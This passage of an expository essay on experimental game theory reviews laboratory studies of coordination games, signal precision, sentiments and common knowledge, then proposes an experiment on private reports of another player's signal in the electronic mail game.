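Subjects therefore reached the predicted equilibrium, but they seem to have done so because they stopped taking the risky action after earning nothing from it. They apparently did not follow the argument, since their written comments gave no sign that they had eliminated actions step by step.

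Cabrales and colleagues tested this explanation with a second game. It has the same unique equilibrium, and when both players know the state is the one most favourable to risk-taking, the critical belief is 0.625 in both games. But in that state the gain from joint risky play falls from 30 to 12, and the loss from taking the risk alone falls from 50 to 20. The smaller stakes shouldn't matter if subjects reasoned their way to the equilibrium, but should slow their learning if they learned from their payoffs.

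They did learn more slowly. With private signals, only four of the eight groups came to play safe at Z. Two always took the risk, and the other two took it about 60 to 66 percent of the time. Rubinstein had predicted that people wouldn't follow the theory in his electronic mail game because they don't reason by mathematical induction. These results suggest that experience can replace induction, but only when mistakes are costly enough.

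### More precise signals and more risk-taking

Neither experiment varied the accuracy of the private signals. Szkup and Trevino varied it in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, where 202 students at New York University played 50 rounds with a fixed partner.

The risky action costs 18 tokens and pays θ if it succeeds. For θ between 0 and 100, it succeeds only if both players take it. The critical belief is 18/θ, so the efficient threshold is 18 and the risk-dominant threshold is 36. The state θ is normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 50. Subjects either saw θ exactly or received private signals of θ with normally distributed errors. In some sessions they also had to state their beliefs.

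| Standard deviation of the error | Predicted threshold | Observed | Observed when subjects stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | several possible | 22.1 | – |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

In theory, more precise signals should make players more cautious. A player with an imprecise signal relies more on the average state of 50, which is encouraging, and expects her partner's signal to be encouraging too. With precise signals, she loses this reassurance, and her threshold approaches 36.

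The subjects instead took the most risks when they knew θ, and more than three-quarters of them used the efficient threshold of 18 in that case. When their signals had an error of only 1, they behaved more like players who knew θ than like players in a global game. Replacing common knowledge with a little noise didn't cause the sudden change that theory predicts.

With an error of 1, subjects gained from this departure from equilibrium, earning an average of 34.5 tokens per round compared with the 23.6 they would have earned by playing the equilibrium. With an error of 20, they earned 29.7, less than the 31.4 from equilibrium play. Subjects kept the same partner throughout, which might have encouraged cooperation, but thresholds were similarly efficient in an extra session with changing partners and precise signals.

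### Reasoning, beliefs and mistakes

One possible explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. In level-k models, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level 0, and so on. According to Szkup and Trevino, Kneeland showed in 2016 that this kind of limited reasoning fits the results of Heinemann and colleagues better than equilibrium does.

Level-k reasoning doesn't easily explain the effect of precision. Suppose a subject always thinks that her partner will take the risky action with probability 2/3. Her threshold would be about 27 with an error of 1, close to the observed 27.6. But it would fall to about 26 with an error of 10 and 23 with an error of 20, while the observed thresholds were 40.2 and 35.8. Szkup and Trevino find that a level-k model can match all three observed thresholds only if level-0 players, who aren't supposed to think strategically,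 also change their behaviour with the precision of the signals.

Random mistakes don't explain the pattern either. In a quantal response equilibrium, players have correct beliefs but sometimes choose the worse action, especially when it lowers their payoff only slightly. No rate of mistakes produces thresholds as high as those observed with signal errors of 10 or 20. With a signal error of 1, some rate produces the right average threshold, but it implies erratic choices, whereas 97 percent of these subjects had a clear or nearly clear threshold.

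Szkup and Trevino instead argue that precise signals make people more optimistic about their partners and imprecise ones make them more pessimistic. They call these biases sentiments. To test this, they asked 58 of the subjects to estimate θ and, after choosing an action, to state the probability that their partner had taken the risky action.

Subjects' estimates of θ were fairly accurate, so misjudged payoffs can't explain the results. Even if subjects had ignored the average state completely, their predicted thresholds would have risen with precision, from 24.7 to 35.4. But, as expected, their beliefs about their partners were higher than in equilibrium with an error of 1 and lower with an error of 20.

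These beliefs support the explanation but don't prove it. Subjects stated them after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choices. Being asked about their beliefs also seems to have changed how they played, since the threshold with an error of 1 was 19.2 in these sessions and 27.6 in the others. There were only 29 pairs, divided among three levels of precision.

The "optimistic" subjects were optimistic only relative to the equilibrium. Their stated beliefs about one another were close to how often people with similar signals actually took the risky action.

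Both players could keep a low threshold because raising it would have gained them very little. Suppose the error is 1 and Ann's partner switches to the risky action at 19.2. Ann's best threshold is then about 20.8. If she also uses 19.2, she makes the wrong choice only when her signal falls between 19.2 and 20.8, which costs her about 0.04 tokens per round, or roughly one US cent. If the players kept responding to each other in this way, the threshold would take more than a dozen further steps to reach 30. Learning from payoffs, which worked for Cabrales and colleagues when the stakes were high, would be very slow here.

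The caution of subjects with imprecise signals is harder to explain this way. With an error of 20, the best response to a partner who switches at 40 is to switch at about 30. Not doing so costs about 0.3 tokens per round, several times as much. Explaining their caution therefore seems to require some source of pessimism, which Szkup and Trevino do not identify.

### When people choose their own precision

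In *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino let 104 students buy their signals before playing the same game. The most precise signal, whose error had a standard deviation of 1, cost 6 tokens, and the least precise, with a standard deviation of 20, cost 1. In equilibrium, both players buy the signal with a standard deviation of 10, which cost 2 tokens, and use a threshold of 28.3.

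In the last 25 rounds, subjects chose the equilibrium precision 35 percent of the time, a higher precision 42 percent of the time and a lower one 23 percent of the time, and they rarely changed this choice. Subjects who bought very precise signals all used threshold strategies, with lower thresholds than predicted. Those who bought very imprecise signals used higher thresholds than predicted, though a quarter of them took the same action whatever their signal.

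Part of this difference may come from who chooses to buy precise information. Someone who intends to take risks has more reason to find out when they will pay off, while a more cautious person may prefer to save the money. Many subjects had a preferred precision from the start, which supports this explanation. But self-selection can't explain the result of the earlier experiment, in which the experimenters assigned the precision.

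Subjects who bought the most precise signals earned more than the equilibrium payoff, even after paying for the signals. They benefited from knowing the state and from having a partner who was also willing to take risks.

### Private messages and public announcements

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, varied what people knew about each other's knowledge, whereas the experiments described so far varied what people knew about the payoffs. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or take a risk by working together. Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports that the four experiments had 1,033 participants and that the researchers created common knowledge by broadcasting the information over a loudspeaker.

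As in the electronic mail game, a few more levels of knowledge about what others know may not be enough for people to work together, but a public announcement makes working together an equilibrium.

*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which people were far more likely to try to coordinate after a public announcement than after messages that gave them only a few levels of knowledge about what the others knew. In one set of studies, participants imagined being hunters who could pursue a large animal together or a small one alone. More of them chose the large animal when a public smoke signal had announced it than when they had learned of it through a series of one-way messages.

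This doesn't show that people work through the levels of knowledge, since a public announcement might simply prompt them to act together. De Freitas and colleagues therefore asked people what characters in short stories would know about each other's knowledge. When two characters had witnessed an event together, participants were 88 percent confident on average that the characters knew about it. They were still 76 percent confident about beliefs with two levels of knowledge about knowledge, and 73 percent about those with six.

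Participants were much less confident when the characters had learned of the event separately. But even when only one character knew that the other had seen the event, participants mistakenly accepted in 23 percent of judgments that the characters could have beliefs about each other's beliefs to any depth. After a public event, they accepted this in 63 percent of judgments.

People therefore seem to recognise public events as a special case without working through every level. This resembles Monderer and Samet's theorem that a single event can generate all the levels at once if everyone is likely to notice it whenever it occurs. Recognising public events in this way may also explain why subjects who know the payoffs exactly, and know that their partners do too, take more risks than we would expect if they reasoned only a few steps. However, De Freitas and colleagues measured judgments about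 fictional characters, not choices with money at stake.

Someone who overestimates how much knowledge is shared may take the risky action alone. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet stress this danger in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020). They designed a two-person coordination game to separate common knowledge from knowledge shared only to a limited depth and used it in three experiments with 802 participants.

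### A test of signals about signals

None of these experiments gives players the private report of another player's signal that they receive in Grafenhofer and Kuhle's model. The closest is *The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2017), which gave subjects random signals unrelated to the payoffs. Such a signal can matter to a subject only because others may respond to theirs. Public signals often determined what subjects did. Highly correlated private signals sometimes did too, even when following them wasn't an equilibrium. In an earlier version, Fehr and Heinemann found that more highly correlated signals were better at moving subjects away from the risk-dominant equilibrium.

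These results suggest that people do use private clues about what others have seen. But they don't show whether one player would rely on her own signal while the other relied on a report of it. The electronic mail game with a random first sender could test this. Suppose the risky action gains 1 when it succeeds and loses 4 when it fails, messages fail 10 percent of the time, and each player's report of the other's count is one too high 5 percent of the time. Without the reports, playing safe is the only equilibrium. With them, two combinations of count and report distinguish the main rules:

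| Rule for taking the risky action | Own count 2, report 1 | Own count 1, report 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own count at least 2 | risky | safe |
| Report at least 2 and own count at least 1 | safe | risky |
| Both at least 2 | safe | safe |
| Both at least 1 | risky | risky |

A pair has divided the roles if one player follows the first rule and the other follows the second. Each combination in the table would come up for a given player in only about 4 percent of good states, so the experimenter should ask subjects in advance what they would do at every combination. Szkup and Trevino did something similar when they asked some subjects to state a threshold before seeing a signal.

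The experiment would also need a group without reports, because people in laboratory versions of the mail game often take the risky action after a few messages even without them. Another group could change partners every round. If pairs divide the roles by learning each other's habits, pairs in this group should divide them much less often.

Varying the accuracy of the reports provides a sharper test. With these payoffs, the divided roles are an equilibrium only if the reports are wrong at most 10 percent of the time, while the two symmetric rules in the table remain equilibria at error rates of up to about 31 percent. If subjects respond to these incentives, raising the error rate from 5 to 20 percent should make pairs abandon the divided roles but still allow them to take the risky action together.
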